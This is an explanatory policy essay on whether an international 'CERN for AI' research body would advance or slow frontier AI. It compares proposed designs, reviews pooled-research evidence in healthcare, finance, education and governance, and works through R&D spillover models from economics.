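# Would an international AI research body advance or slow frontier AI capabilities?

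## What is being proposed, and what "advance" and "slow" mean

An international AI research body is an organisation, funded and overseen by several states, that does AI research or pays others to do it. An agency that only sets rules or checks whether developers follow them does not count. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have been proposing such a body since 2017, usually under the name "CERN for AI". They disagree about how it would affect frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some expect a joint effort to produce better systems sooner than separate national efforts could. Others want the body because it might slow frontier development until someone knows how to control the next systems. Part of the disagreement arises because the name covers institutions with little in common.

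### A borrowed name

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, founded in 1954. Chatham House, the London policy institute, traces it to the effort to rebuild European science after the Second World War, when Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied governments for a joint laboratory. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them could afford alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and each has one vote on its governing council. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article by researchers in Science|Business, adds that a treaty gives CERN legitimacy and steady funding, and that CERN takes only public money, which keeps private interests out of its decisions.

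The model appeals for AI because training a leading system takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and few universities or small states can pay for it. A shared data centre would replace the shared accelerator. The comparison is loose, though. As Chatham House points out, CERN does fundamental physics, whereas the safety of an AI system depends partly on values and on where people use it. CERN also has no commercial rivals in building colliders. An AI body would start among companies that already build the systems it wants to study, and the name doesn't indicate what should happen to those companies.

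The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed the idea at a 2017 summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security-policy centre. He made the case again that July in a newspaper article, which the blog New Savanna (2017) discussed at the time and Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that university laboratories were too small to gather the range of talent that the hard problems needed. Company laboratories had the resources, he said, but the need to report quarterly results led them to focus on narrow tasks such as placing advertisements. He envied CERN's thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. At the time, he had AI for medicine in mind. By October 2023, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, Marcus was backing a CERN for AI safety, arguing, much as before, that the problems might be too complex for any one laboratory and of too little financial interest to the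 large companies.

Others have used the name for different proposals. *CERN for AI* collects appeals by CLAIRE, a European research network that has used the phrase since 2018 and wants publicly owned computing infrastructure with research and early-stage development attached. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a partnership of researchers and companies to develop advanced AI and called it "akin to" CERN (Research Professional News, *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025). The researchers in Science|Business objected that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model at all.

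Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, supplied the distinctions that this talk had lacked. They listed eight things an international institution might do about AI and sorted them into two families, one for researching, developing and spreading the technology, the other for making and enforcing rules. From these they built four model institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the state of the science, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
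- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor whether states keep to them.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire cutting-edge systems and widen access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers, engineers and compute together to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

Only the Collaborative and the Safety Project have AI research or development as their main function, and only the Safety Project is modelled on CERN. Ho and colleagues drew on organisations such as Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, for the Collaborative. A Collaborative could therefore buy access to AI from existing developers and never train a frontier model of its own.

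People still use the CERN label loosely. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, found four meanings among 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that label: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models. The count comes second-hand, from a reply to the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. According to a note in the reply, its writer drafted it with the AI model Claude, so the wording of the four meanings may not be the institute's own.

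### Four designs

The Simon Institute's headings describe what people hope for from an international body. Its effect on the frontier is easier to judge by asking what it would build and whether the companies would keep developing AI alongside it. Sorted by these two questions, most proposals fit one of four designs.

An additional lab would build general-purpose models alongside the companies, which would carry on as before. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed one for Europe with a budget of €35 billion over three years. The lab's stated mission is trustworthy AI, which it would pursue through several research bets at once. But the plan also calls for competitive computing infrastructure, and the Centre's *EU needs a CERN moment* gives the aim as European leadership in advanced general-purpose AI, so a safety mission does not by itself rule out building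 stronger models.

A safety-only body studies how to make advanced AI reliable and controllable and does not try to build stronger models. The clearest case is the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues. It would have its own compute and engineers but would get its models through agreements with the leading developers. This dependence is the design's weak point, because companies have commercial reasons to guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to copy the model. Ho and colleagues thought this problem was manageable for some kinds of work. Researchers can develop tests of a model's behaviour while using it remotely, as a customer would. Work on the model's inner mechanisms needs the weights, but it may not need the newest and most sensitive models. Chatham House was more worried that findings would arrive late and that working behind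 the frontier would put off good researchers.

An applied body develops AI for public purposes such as medicine, education or science, and can often start from models that others have trained. Marcus's original idea fits this category. In 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers also recommended a body of this kind, a "distributed institute" to support the use of AI in science. Nebojša Nakićenović, the group's deputy chair, told Research Professional News that von der Leyen's plan was consistent with that recommendation, although in her announcement she spoke of developing advanced AI systems, which is closer to an additional lab.

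An exclusive body carries out the most advanced AI development, which states forbid or license everywhere else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but developers generally mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Member states would ban all training runs above a set size outside the consortium and make cloud-computing providers enforce the ban. The paper suggests a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) per training run. The consortium would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones. If that worked, it would slowly expand their abilities, and otherwise it would stop building. Narrow AI, made for specific tasks, could flourish outside the consortium. The Future of Life Institute's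 *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) outlines a similar arrangement, with frontier training in one facility and a separate agency to monitor everyone's compute.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* claims that almost nobody argues openly for merging the companies' efforts under a pause. That may hold for mainstream politics, but these two proposals come close, and so does a plan from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes that companies and countries cooperate first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, and only then pool their efforts to scale AI well beyond human intelligence. The collaboration would begin close to a safety-only body and end as the world's leading AI developer. He leaves open whether it should absorb existing development or run alongside it. The order in which the body takes up its tasks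 may therefore affect the pace of AI more than its founding treaty does.

### What a body could change

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American-owned companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best models with openly published weights are Chinese and some months behind. A co-author of one "CERN for AI" report, commenting on the newsletter Silicon Continent in 2026, thought that these open models were falling further behind, and no longer favoured a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the leading companies. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* similarly argues that a new public laboratory would trail those companies by two or three generations of models unless they paused.

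If that forecast is right, the new laboratory would not raise the highest capability reached, meaning what the best system in the world can do at a given date. It might not change how fast that capability rises either, unless the companies learn from its research or feel pressure to compete with it. But if it published its weights, many more organisations would hold a model close to the frontier. The number of actors who hold a capability matters separately from the capability itself, because each of them could misuse it, have it stolen or skimp on safety to keep up.

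A project could also raise the capability ceiling while slowing the rate of progress. For example, it could make one very large training run that puts it far ahead of everyone else, then make no further advances for a year. It would seem to have advanced AI if judged by the ceiling just after the run, but to have slowed it if judged by progress over the following twelve months. Proposals that promise to "slow" AI are often vague about whether they mean a lower ceiling or slower progress, and a delay of a few months at a critical point is a much smaller change than a permanently lower ceiling.

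A body can also change the order in which capabilities arrive. A note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities while promoting useful ones, such as forecasting and help with ethical deliberation. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, ranks automated AI research as the most dangerous capability. This means AI systems doing the work of improving AI, which could make each advance speed up the next. Speeding up helpful or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential development. A body that managed this might make the outcome much safer without changing the overall pace, though the note's author is unsure whether it is technically feasible.

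Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that would move several of these quantities in opposite directions. A group of democracies led by the United States would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise make, and members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The larger runs would raise the ceiling and bring powerful AI sooner, as the note states explicitly. The ban would cut the number of developers, ideally to one. With no rival close behind, the project could then slow down at the most dangerous stage, even if only by pausing for a few months at a time. The note readily accepts earlier AGI in return for that control. Whether the project "advances" AI therefore depends on which quantity one measures and when.

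### Compared with what?

A body's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Because the counterfactual is not observed, people have to assume one, and those who agree about everything a body would do can still disagree about its effect if their assumptions differ.

The MAGIC proposal is a convenient test, since it combines a ban for everyone else with a laboratory that carries on. Imagine, with invented numbers, that the laboratory triples the compute in its largest training run every year. After two years its runs are nine times larger. If the companies would have multiplied theirs by five each year, the largest run would have grown twenty-five-fold, and the consortium has held it to about a third of that size. If states would have imposed the same ban with no laboratory attached, runs would not have grown at all,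 and the consortium is the only thing pushing the frontier forward. Nothing about the consortium differs between the two cases. (Compute is only a rough stand-in for capability, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations.)

A full pause is not the present course, but it is still a relevant comparison. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause. He said "I think so" and described his old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). An exclusive body might be a natural place for that collaboration. Whether it would then slow AI depends on whether the companies would have paused without it, and Hassabis's answer was conditional on all the others being willing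 to pause.

Forethought's note on the ideal project works through three more likely alternatives:

- Against private companies under regulation, an international monopoly would probably reduce racing and leave more time for safety, but centralisation might also reduce innovation.
- Against a project run by the United States alone, pooled resources could give a larger lead, and with it more room to pause. More bureaucracy could equally make the project fall behind its competitors.
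- Against a project led by the United Nations, a coalition of democracies would be easier to set up but less likely to include China, which could bring on the very race it was meant to prevent.

The case for calling the same project slow therefore depends on what it is compared with. The strength of that case depends on a political forecast that nobody can make with much confidence.

The effect of an international body also depends on what its staff and equipment would otherwise be doing. Ho and colleagues hoped that a prestigious safety project would add to the world's safety research by attracting researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. They also saw that it might draw safety specialists out of the companies, where they are closest to the systems that need watching. That would mostly move safety research, perhaps to a worse place. Similarly, an engineer whom an additional lab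 hires away from a leading company adds less to the frontier than one who would have left the field, and the move may even slow the company down. When chips are scarce, those that a public body buys are unavailable to other developers.

Political effort may be the scarcest input. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a lack of enforcement and political will holds AI safety back more than a lack of research does, and that governments should first agree binding limits on dangerous AI and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify them. On that view, even a laboratory that did useful work could leave the frontier moving faster than it otherwise would have, if ministers spent years negotiating its budget that they would otherwise have spent negotiating the limits. Chatham House sees less of a conflict between the two and suggests that a research body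 could complement treaties, standards and national law.

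## Pooled research in healthcare, education, finance and governance

Advocates of an international body often begin with its public benefits, such as better diagnosis, teaching, crime detection and advice to governments. These are mainly arguments for an applied body. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Scattered data, small research budgets and weak commercial rewards hold back useful AI in healthcare, education, finance and governance.
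2. If countries pooled their data, money and researchers, those obstacles would largely disappear.
3. An international body that did the pooling would therefore speed up innovation.

The conclusion also assumes that companies or existing institutions would not have done the work anyway, and that hospitals, schools and banks are short of research rather than legal permission, trust or trained staff.

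In May 2022, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University made one of the fullest versions of this case in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. They proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute that the United States and like-minded allies would fund and govern together. They argued that projects with high fixed costs make sense only when many researchers share the equipment, and that countries acting alone would each pay for the same computing infrastructure. Medical AI that works fairly for everyone needs data from patients around the world. The institute would also take on research that companies neglect.

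The proposal was modest. The institute would sit in an existing American university, and its founders could at first rent computing power from commercial providers. Zhang and colleagues said facilities like CERN's were beyond its scope. One model they examined was the US government's National AI Research Institutes, each of which received at most $4 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the Centre for Future Generations wants for its European lab.

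Zhang and colleagues offer fairly thin evidence that collaboration produces better research. They cite a Georgetown University analysis of papers published between 2010 and 2019, which found that internationally co-written papers were more likely to be highly cited. Papers with authors from four or more countries did best. But strong researchers may simply find foreign partners more easily, so the figures don't show that collaboration improved the work. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledged that there were few systematic, quantitative studies of how well the institutes they took as models had performed. Results from the individual fields are a more direct test.

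### Healthcare

Each hospital has records only for its own patients, and privacy rules make it hard to share them. A model trained on one hospital's data may therefore fail at another, where the patients are older or the X-ray machines come from a different manufacturer.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions in North and South America, Europe and Asia trained a model together without moving any patient data. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes the model, called EXAM. It used a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results taken when a patient arrived in the emergency department to predict how much oxygen support the patient would need 24 and 72 hours later.

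The method, federated learning, works in rounds. A central server sends the model to every hospital, and each one trains its copy on its own patients' data. The hospitals send back only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, counting hospitals with more data more heavily, and sends out the updated model for the next round. EXAM went through 200 rounds on 16,148 cases in total. Because an attacker might be able to reconstruct images from the weight changes, the team also tried sending only the largest quarter of them, and the model did about as well.

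Dayan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later needed a treatment than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. For the 24-hour prediction, models that hospitals had trained alone averaged 0.795 on their own patients and 0.667 on patients from all the hospitals, while EXAM averaged 0.920 on both tests. EXAM also scored 0.944 at three hospitals that had taken no part in the training, although all three were in Massachusetts, as were several of the training hospitals. No African hospital took part at any stage.

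Later studies suggest that small hospitals gain most from this kind of sharing. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a neural network and by almost nothing (0.0018) for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The large gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients in the data. In an Austrian study of delirium, *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, models from eleven single hospitals scored between 0.633 and 0.829, with better scores at the large hospitals. A model trained on all the records together reached 0.855. Pooling could therefore help the weakest hospital a lot but the strongest only a little, which is a problem because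 the strongest hospitals tend to hold the most data. An international funder could help by paying large hospitals to take part.

EXAM also shows that hospitals can pool their knowledge without a permanent international laboratory. The chip company NVIDIA organised the study. Institutions joined between March and May 2020, and the model was public by the end of October, far faster than governments could have negotiated a treaty. The pandemic probably made hospitals unusually willing to cooperate, and a company may have less reason to coordinate work on a disease that attracts less attention.

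The Protein Data Bank is stronger evidence for the value of lasting public institutions. Scientists founded this free archive of proteins' three-dimensional shapes in 1971, and organisations in the United States, Europe and Japan now run it jointly. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years. Researchers deposited their results in a common format, and journals came to require them to do so. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, on this archive and on public databases of sequences. In 2020 AlphaFold won the field's main prediction contest, and for many proteins its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory experiments. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental research organisation, later published more than 200 million predictions in a free database.

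The argument from weak commercial reward looks right for shared data, since no company would have had much reason to pay for five decades of protein structures that its competitors could also use. The history gives less support to a public laboratory that builds the models, since a company built AlphaFold and did it very well. AlphaFold was also a favourable case, because a protein's shape has a fairly clear right answer and contest organisers could check predictions against it. Hospital records are much messier. The EXAM model, for example, learned from the oxygen that patients had received, but early in the pandemic doctors often gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution to patients who may not have needed it.

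In healthcare, pooling mainly adds larger and more varied data, with the greatest benefit for small hospitals and rare conditions. Common formats, a trusted coordinator and steady funding for archives would provide most of this benefit. The body would not need to train general-purpose models, and AlphaFold, a specialised system, did not directly advance frontier AI capabilities.

### Finance

Money laundering is well suited to pooled analysis because criminals exploit banks' inability to see each other's accounts. Someone might pass stolen money through accounts at five banks in three countries. Each bank would see one ordinary payment arrive and another leave, and only someone who could follow the whole chain would find it odd. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has studied how much a wider view would help. BIS (2023) puts the amount laundered each year at $2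 trillion to $5 trillion, or 2 to 5% of the world's economic output, and the share that authorities seize at less than 1%.

The Nordic centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, ran Project Aurora as a proof of concept with Lucinity, an Icelandic software company. According to FinTech Global's *BIS Innovation Hub uses AI and data analytics*, the partners built a large synthetic dataset that imitated domestic and cross-border payments. They combined AI with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let institutions analyse data jointly without revealing all of it to each other. Institutions usually apply fixed rules to transactions, such as flagging payments above a certain size. Aurora instead looked for suspicious patterns of behaviour across the network of payments, and BIS concluded that this was better at detecting money-laundering networks.

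That conclusion gives some support to the claim that scattered data is a real obstacle, but the test used synthetic data, in which the designers decide what laundering looks like. A method that finds their patterns may do less well against criminals who change tactics once they know that banks are sharing information. The partners could also pool the data freely because the customers were invented, whereas real banks have to satisfy privacy and bank-secrecy laws in every country concerned.

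BIS followed Aurora with *Project Hertha* (2025), a collaboration with the Bank of England that needed less sharing between banks. It examined what the operator of an electronic payment system could spot using as few data points as possible. Such an operator already handles transactions between many banks, so it can see activity across them without asking for new data. To measure what the operator's analysis added, BIS compared it with a model of banks monitoring accounts in isolation. A single country could adopt this arrangement for its own payment system. International cooperation matters more when money crosses borders and no single operator sees the whole route.

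Small budgets and weak commercial reward are much less of a problem here. FinTech Global cites an estimate that the cost of complying with financial-crime rules reached $274 billion by 2022, so there is a large market for better software. A bank has limited reason to catch laundering that mostly passes through other banks, but regulators can change that with rules and fines. An applied body could contribute shared test data and trials of privacy technology, and BIS already does some of this. Using the technology in practice would still require legislators to decide who may see whose payments.

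### Education

In education, the main question is whether AI is limited by a lack of pooled research or by local delivery. Companies already sell general chatbots that can explain most school subjects, and several recent experiments tested how much students learned from AI under fairly realistic conditions.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which instructors designed whatever AI tools they thought would help their students. Some built tutors that asked questions before giving answers. Others let students interview simulated customers or managers. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, then compared how exam results changed from earlier years.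 Students sat the exams without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when measured by student, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59.

Li and colleagues credit local design, since earlier studies found that students did worse with generic or centrally designed tools. Their trial can't confirm this, because no class received a centrally designed tool for comparison. The instructors also had some central help, as the research team gave them technical support and a platform for sharing ideas, which is a small form of pooling.

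Generic tools do not always harm learning, either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with an ordinary chatbot and some without. Those with AI access scored higher on tests taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. A better model would not obviously help the second group, who needed a reason to do the writing themselves.

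*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) gives some idea of what an AI tutor needs besides a good model. It reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, the platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM drafted messages and a human tutor checked them. Pupils helped by the supervised AI answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The supervised AI's advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the AI may have been no better. Still, matching a trained tutor would be valuable if it let each tutor help more pupils at once.

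The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most a tiny change. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Eedi also gave LearnLM explanations of the misconception behind each wrong answer. A public library of such explanations, in many languages and for many curricula, might help tutoring in some of the ways the Protein Data Bank helped biology, but companies that own this material have little reason to give it to competitors.

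Pooled research could also improve testing. Developers often change a product before a conventional trial ends. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes parallel trials that practitioners ran in biology, chemistry and physics classes preparing for English school exams, so that evidence could keep up with changes to the software. An applied body could run the same test in many countries and publish the failures too. Teachers would still have to fit the tools to their own classes, and on present evidence that local work matters at least as much as the model.

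### Governance

All governments need to know what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and which policies work. Much of this knowledge is equally useful to every government, and companies have little reason to produce it for free. Small states can't each afford specialists to gather it. In principle, the case for sharing the cost is strong.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, assessing existing research and writing annual reports that inform policy without recommending particular measures. The panel resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues described. It does not run experiments or build models, so it falls outside the definition of an international AI research body.

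The panel can save governments a lot of duplicated reading, and its reports may be taken seriously in countries that distrust American or Chinese sources. It is less able to solve the scattered-data problem, because a few companies hold the most important evidence about frontier AI, such as internal test results and the abilities of unreleased models. Forty governments that pool what they know still won't have that evidence. Getting it would require laws or agreements with developers. An annual report also goes out of date quickly when companies release several new models a year.

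Zhang and colleagues wanted their institute to collect evidence, study how AI interacts with law, public purchasing and privacy, and host meetings where member countries could agree on norms. They considered developing norms one of its most important contributions. They limited membership to like-minded countries, which would make agreement easier but exclude China, one of the two leading developers of AI. A UN panel can include China, but its broader membership makes agreement harder.

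Forecasting is a more practical candidate for shared research. Governments could put the same questions about AI to the same groups of experts, keep the answers and score them once the outcomes were known. By pooling hundreds of questions, they could learn which forecasters or AI systems are reliable sooner than one country could by asking a few questions a year. This is plausible, but governance has no measure comparable to an exam score or an AUC, and a good forecast helps only if ministers act on it. Pooling here would probably improve the evidence available to governments more than it would speed up any technology.

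### What companies already produce

The most serious objection to the sector argument is that much of this innovation is arriving without an international body. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, an AI system for medical diagnosis. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, rather than starting from a summary of the patient, and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. A simulated panel of clinical experts works through each decision.

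Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases.

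The physicians worked alone, whereas a real hospital would refer a puzzling case to specialists. The patients were also simulated, so the study doesn't show whether real patients would recover sooner. Even so, such a wide margin makes it hard to argue that medical AI can't advance unless governments pool their budgets. Companies were also involved in most of the earlier examples. DeepMind built AlphaFold, NVIDIA coordinated EXAM, Google supplied the tutor in the British schools and Lucinity worked on Aurora.

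If companies can build the systems, the slowest step is often getting people to use them, and more research money alone would not change that. EXAM performed well in 2020, but when the study appeared a year later, no regulator had approved the model, and its developers said it was for research only. Microsoft's next step is a study in a Boston hospital, but EconoTimes reports no start date. In the university trial by Li and colleagues, one instructor noticed that some students used the AI a lot while the rest used it once.

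An international body could work directly on adoption. For example, it could test a diagnostic system on real patients in ten countries under one protocol and give all ten regulators the same results. Companies have mixed incentives to do this useful research, since an independent trial might show that their product doesn't work. But such a body would be quite different from the laboratory that the CERN comparison suggests, because it would spend most of its money on doctors, teachers and data managers, and relatively little on chips.

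### Diseases, languages and countries with small markets

Defenders of pooling can reply that companies mostly build for customers who can pay. Companies have more reason to build diagnostic software for a hospital in Boston than to build tools for a rural clinic treating a parasitic disease or a school system that teaches in a language with few speakers and little digital text. The Microsoft study isn't evidence against this argument, because its cases came from an American journal and a database of emergency admissions.

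There is some evidence that pooled research works in these settings. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* compared several ways of training a model to classify diseases using records from different health facilities. Two federated models clearly outperformed models trained at a single facility, and one matched a model trained centrally on all the data. Both also performed better than the central model at facilities outside the training group. Health services that can't build a large shared database could therefore still get most of the benefit of having one, and perhaps a bit more.

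A trial in Nigeria is the reply's best support from education, but it also complicates the reply. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) evaluated a six-week programme for the World Bank, a government-owned lender to developing countries. Secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a commercial chatbot. The paper reports gains of 0.23 standard deviations in English, the main outcome, and 0.31 on a broader test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that the programme outperformed 80% of the interventions in a database of randomised trials in developing countries.

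According to ICTworks, teachers opened each session with a suggested prompt, then guided the students and led a discussion at the end. The trial tested the chatbot and this teaching together, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers' attention. An international institution focused on a place that a software company might have ignored, which fits the reply. But it used an existing model and supplied the missing programme, trained teachers and careful evaluation. Commercial chatbots also work best in English, and a programme in a smaller Nigerian language might have needed new data and further training of the model.

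The case for pooled research in these sectors is therefore strongest where the potential users are poor or few, and where the missing input is something everyone can share, such as medical data, text in a neglected language or an independent trial. An applied body with a fairly small budget could supply these. It might also buy access to commercial models in bulk, as the Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues could. Companies' general models will probably close some of these gaps as they improve, so the body would have to keep checking that it was still needed.

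Most of this work would have little direct effect on frontier AI, because it starts from models that companies have already trained or produces specialised ones. The exception is basic research. Zhang and colleagues wanted their institute to study new model architectures and ways for models to learn from far less data. A method that lets a model learn a language from a small collection of texts would greatly help that language's speakers. If the institute published it, the leading AI companies could use it too, and they have the compute to gain the most from it.

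## What economic theory and race models predict

Companies that can use a public institute's published methods might do less research of their own, or more. Economists have long studied such spillovers, the benefits of one organisation's research that reach others without payment. Their models predict when firms that pool research will do more of it in total and when they will do less. Race models predict when competitors will skimp on safety to get ahead. Both kinds of model leave out much that matters in AI, but they help identify the facts that an international body's effect depends on.

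### Rivals and research partners

Much of the economic literature builds on a short paper by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Their model has two firms that make the same product. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research makes production cheaper. If firm 1 does an amount x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, each unit that firm 1 makes costs it

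A − x₁ − βx₂

Here A is the cost without any research, and β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. At β = 0.2, firm 2's research cuts firm 1's costs by a fifth as much as it cuts firm 2's own. x units of research cost γx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The selling price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output, so the price falls as they produce more.

The way to solve the model is to start at the end. Once the research is done, each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. Firm 1 then makes

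[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

Each unit of firm 2's research (x₂) lowers firm 1's production costs, which raises firm 1's output by 2β/3b. It also makes firm 2 a stronger competitor, which lowers firm 1's output by 1/3b. The net effect on firm 1's output is positive only if β is more than one half.

Back at the research stage, a firm acting alone counts only what its research does for its own profit, and the weight on that is 2 − β. Firms that plan their research together, to maximise their combined profit, also count the effect on each other, which has the weight 2β − 1. The sum of the two weights is 1 + β. If both firms do the same amount, rivals each do

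x* = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

and research partners, who still compete for customers, each do

x̂ = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The only difference is that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, so partners do more research than rivals when β is above one half and less when it is below.

With b = 1, γ = 2, a = 30, A = 20 and β = 0.2, rivals each do 10 × 1.8 / (9 − 2.16) = 2.63 units of research, and partners each do 10 × 1.2 / (9 − 1.44) = 1.59. Partners do less because much of the gain from one firm's research would come from taking the other's sales. At β = 0.8, rivals each do only 1.75, since a competitor would get most of the benefit without doing the research. Partners each do 3.13, because they count that benefit as their own.

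Partners earn more in both cases. At β = 0.2, each partner makes a profit of 13.2, compared with 12.3 for each rival, while doing 40% less research. So if AI companies were keen to join a common research programme, that would not show that it would speed up research, because they might like it for letting them all slow down.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered firms that cooperate in both research and selling, much as if they had merged. They concluded in the 1988 paper that, for spillovers up to about 0.4, these fully cooperating firms do at least as much research as rivals. That ranking rested on an inequality printed the wrong way round, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum. At low spillovers, rivals do at least as much research as fully cooperating firms, and more than firms that cooperate only in research. With the numbers above and β = 0.2, fully cooperating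 firms do 1.83 each, which is more than firms that cooperate only in research but well below the rivals' 2.63.

None of these arrangements produces as much research as would be best for firms and consumers together, which at β = 0.2 is 4.69 per firm. This benchmark leaves out accidents and misuse, so in the model more research is better until it costs more than it saves. People who want an international body to slow the frontier reject that assumption, but they can still use the model to predict how much research firms will do without accepting its benchmark.

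### Sharing results is different from planning together

The partners in this example agree on how much research to do but share no more information than before. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, complained that economists had used the same names for different agreements. Some firms set their research budgets jointly but keep their results to themselves, some share all their results but set their own budgets, and some set budgets jointly and share all their results.

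*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) found that firms that share all their R&D but set their own R&D budgets improve technology less than firms that work separately. Firms that share all their R&D and set budgets together produce the largest combined gain for themselves and consumers when they compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price.

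The formulas of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin give the same pattern if full sharing means β = 1, as they interpreted it in 1990. The table uses the same numbers as before and shows effective research, which is the total cut in each firm's unit cost from its own research and the other firm's research that reaches it.

| Arrangement | Normal spillover 0.2 | Normal spillover 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 3.16 | 3.16 |
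| Joint budgets, no extra sharing | 1.90 | 5.63 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Full sharing and joint budgets | 8.00 | 8.00 |

With full sharing and separate budgets, each firm does only 1.43 units of research because it knows its competitor will get everything it discovers. At a normal spillover of 0.2, sharing cuts each firm's research spending by about 70%, but effective research falls by only about 10% because each firm can now use both sets of results. This supports Hinloopen's point that firms can spend less after pooling without learning much less. Budgets alone therefore wouldn't reliably show whether an international body had slowed AI.

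The 8.00 for full sharing with joint budgets is probably too high. The model adds the two firms' discoveries together as if they never overlapped. If two AI companies are working on nearly the same ideas, sharing saves them money but teaches each of them less.

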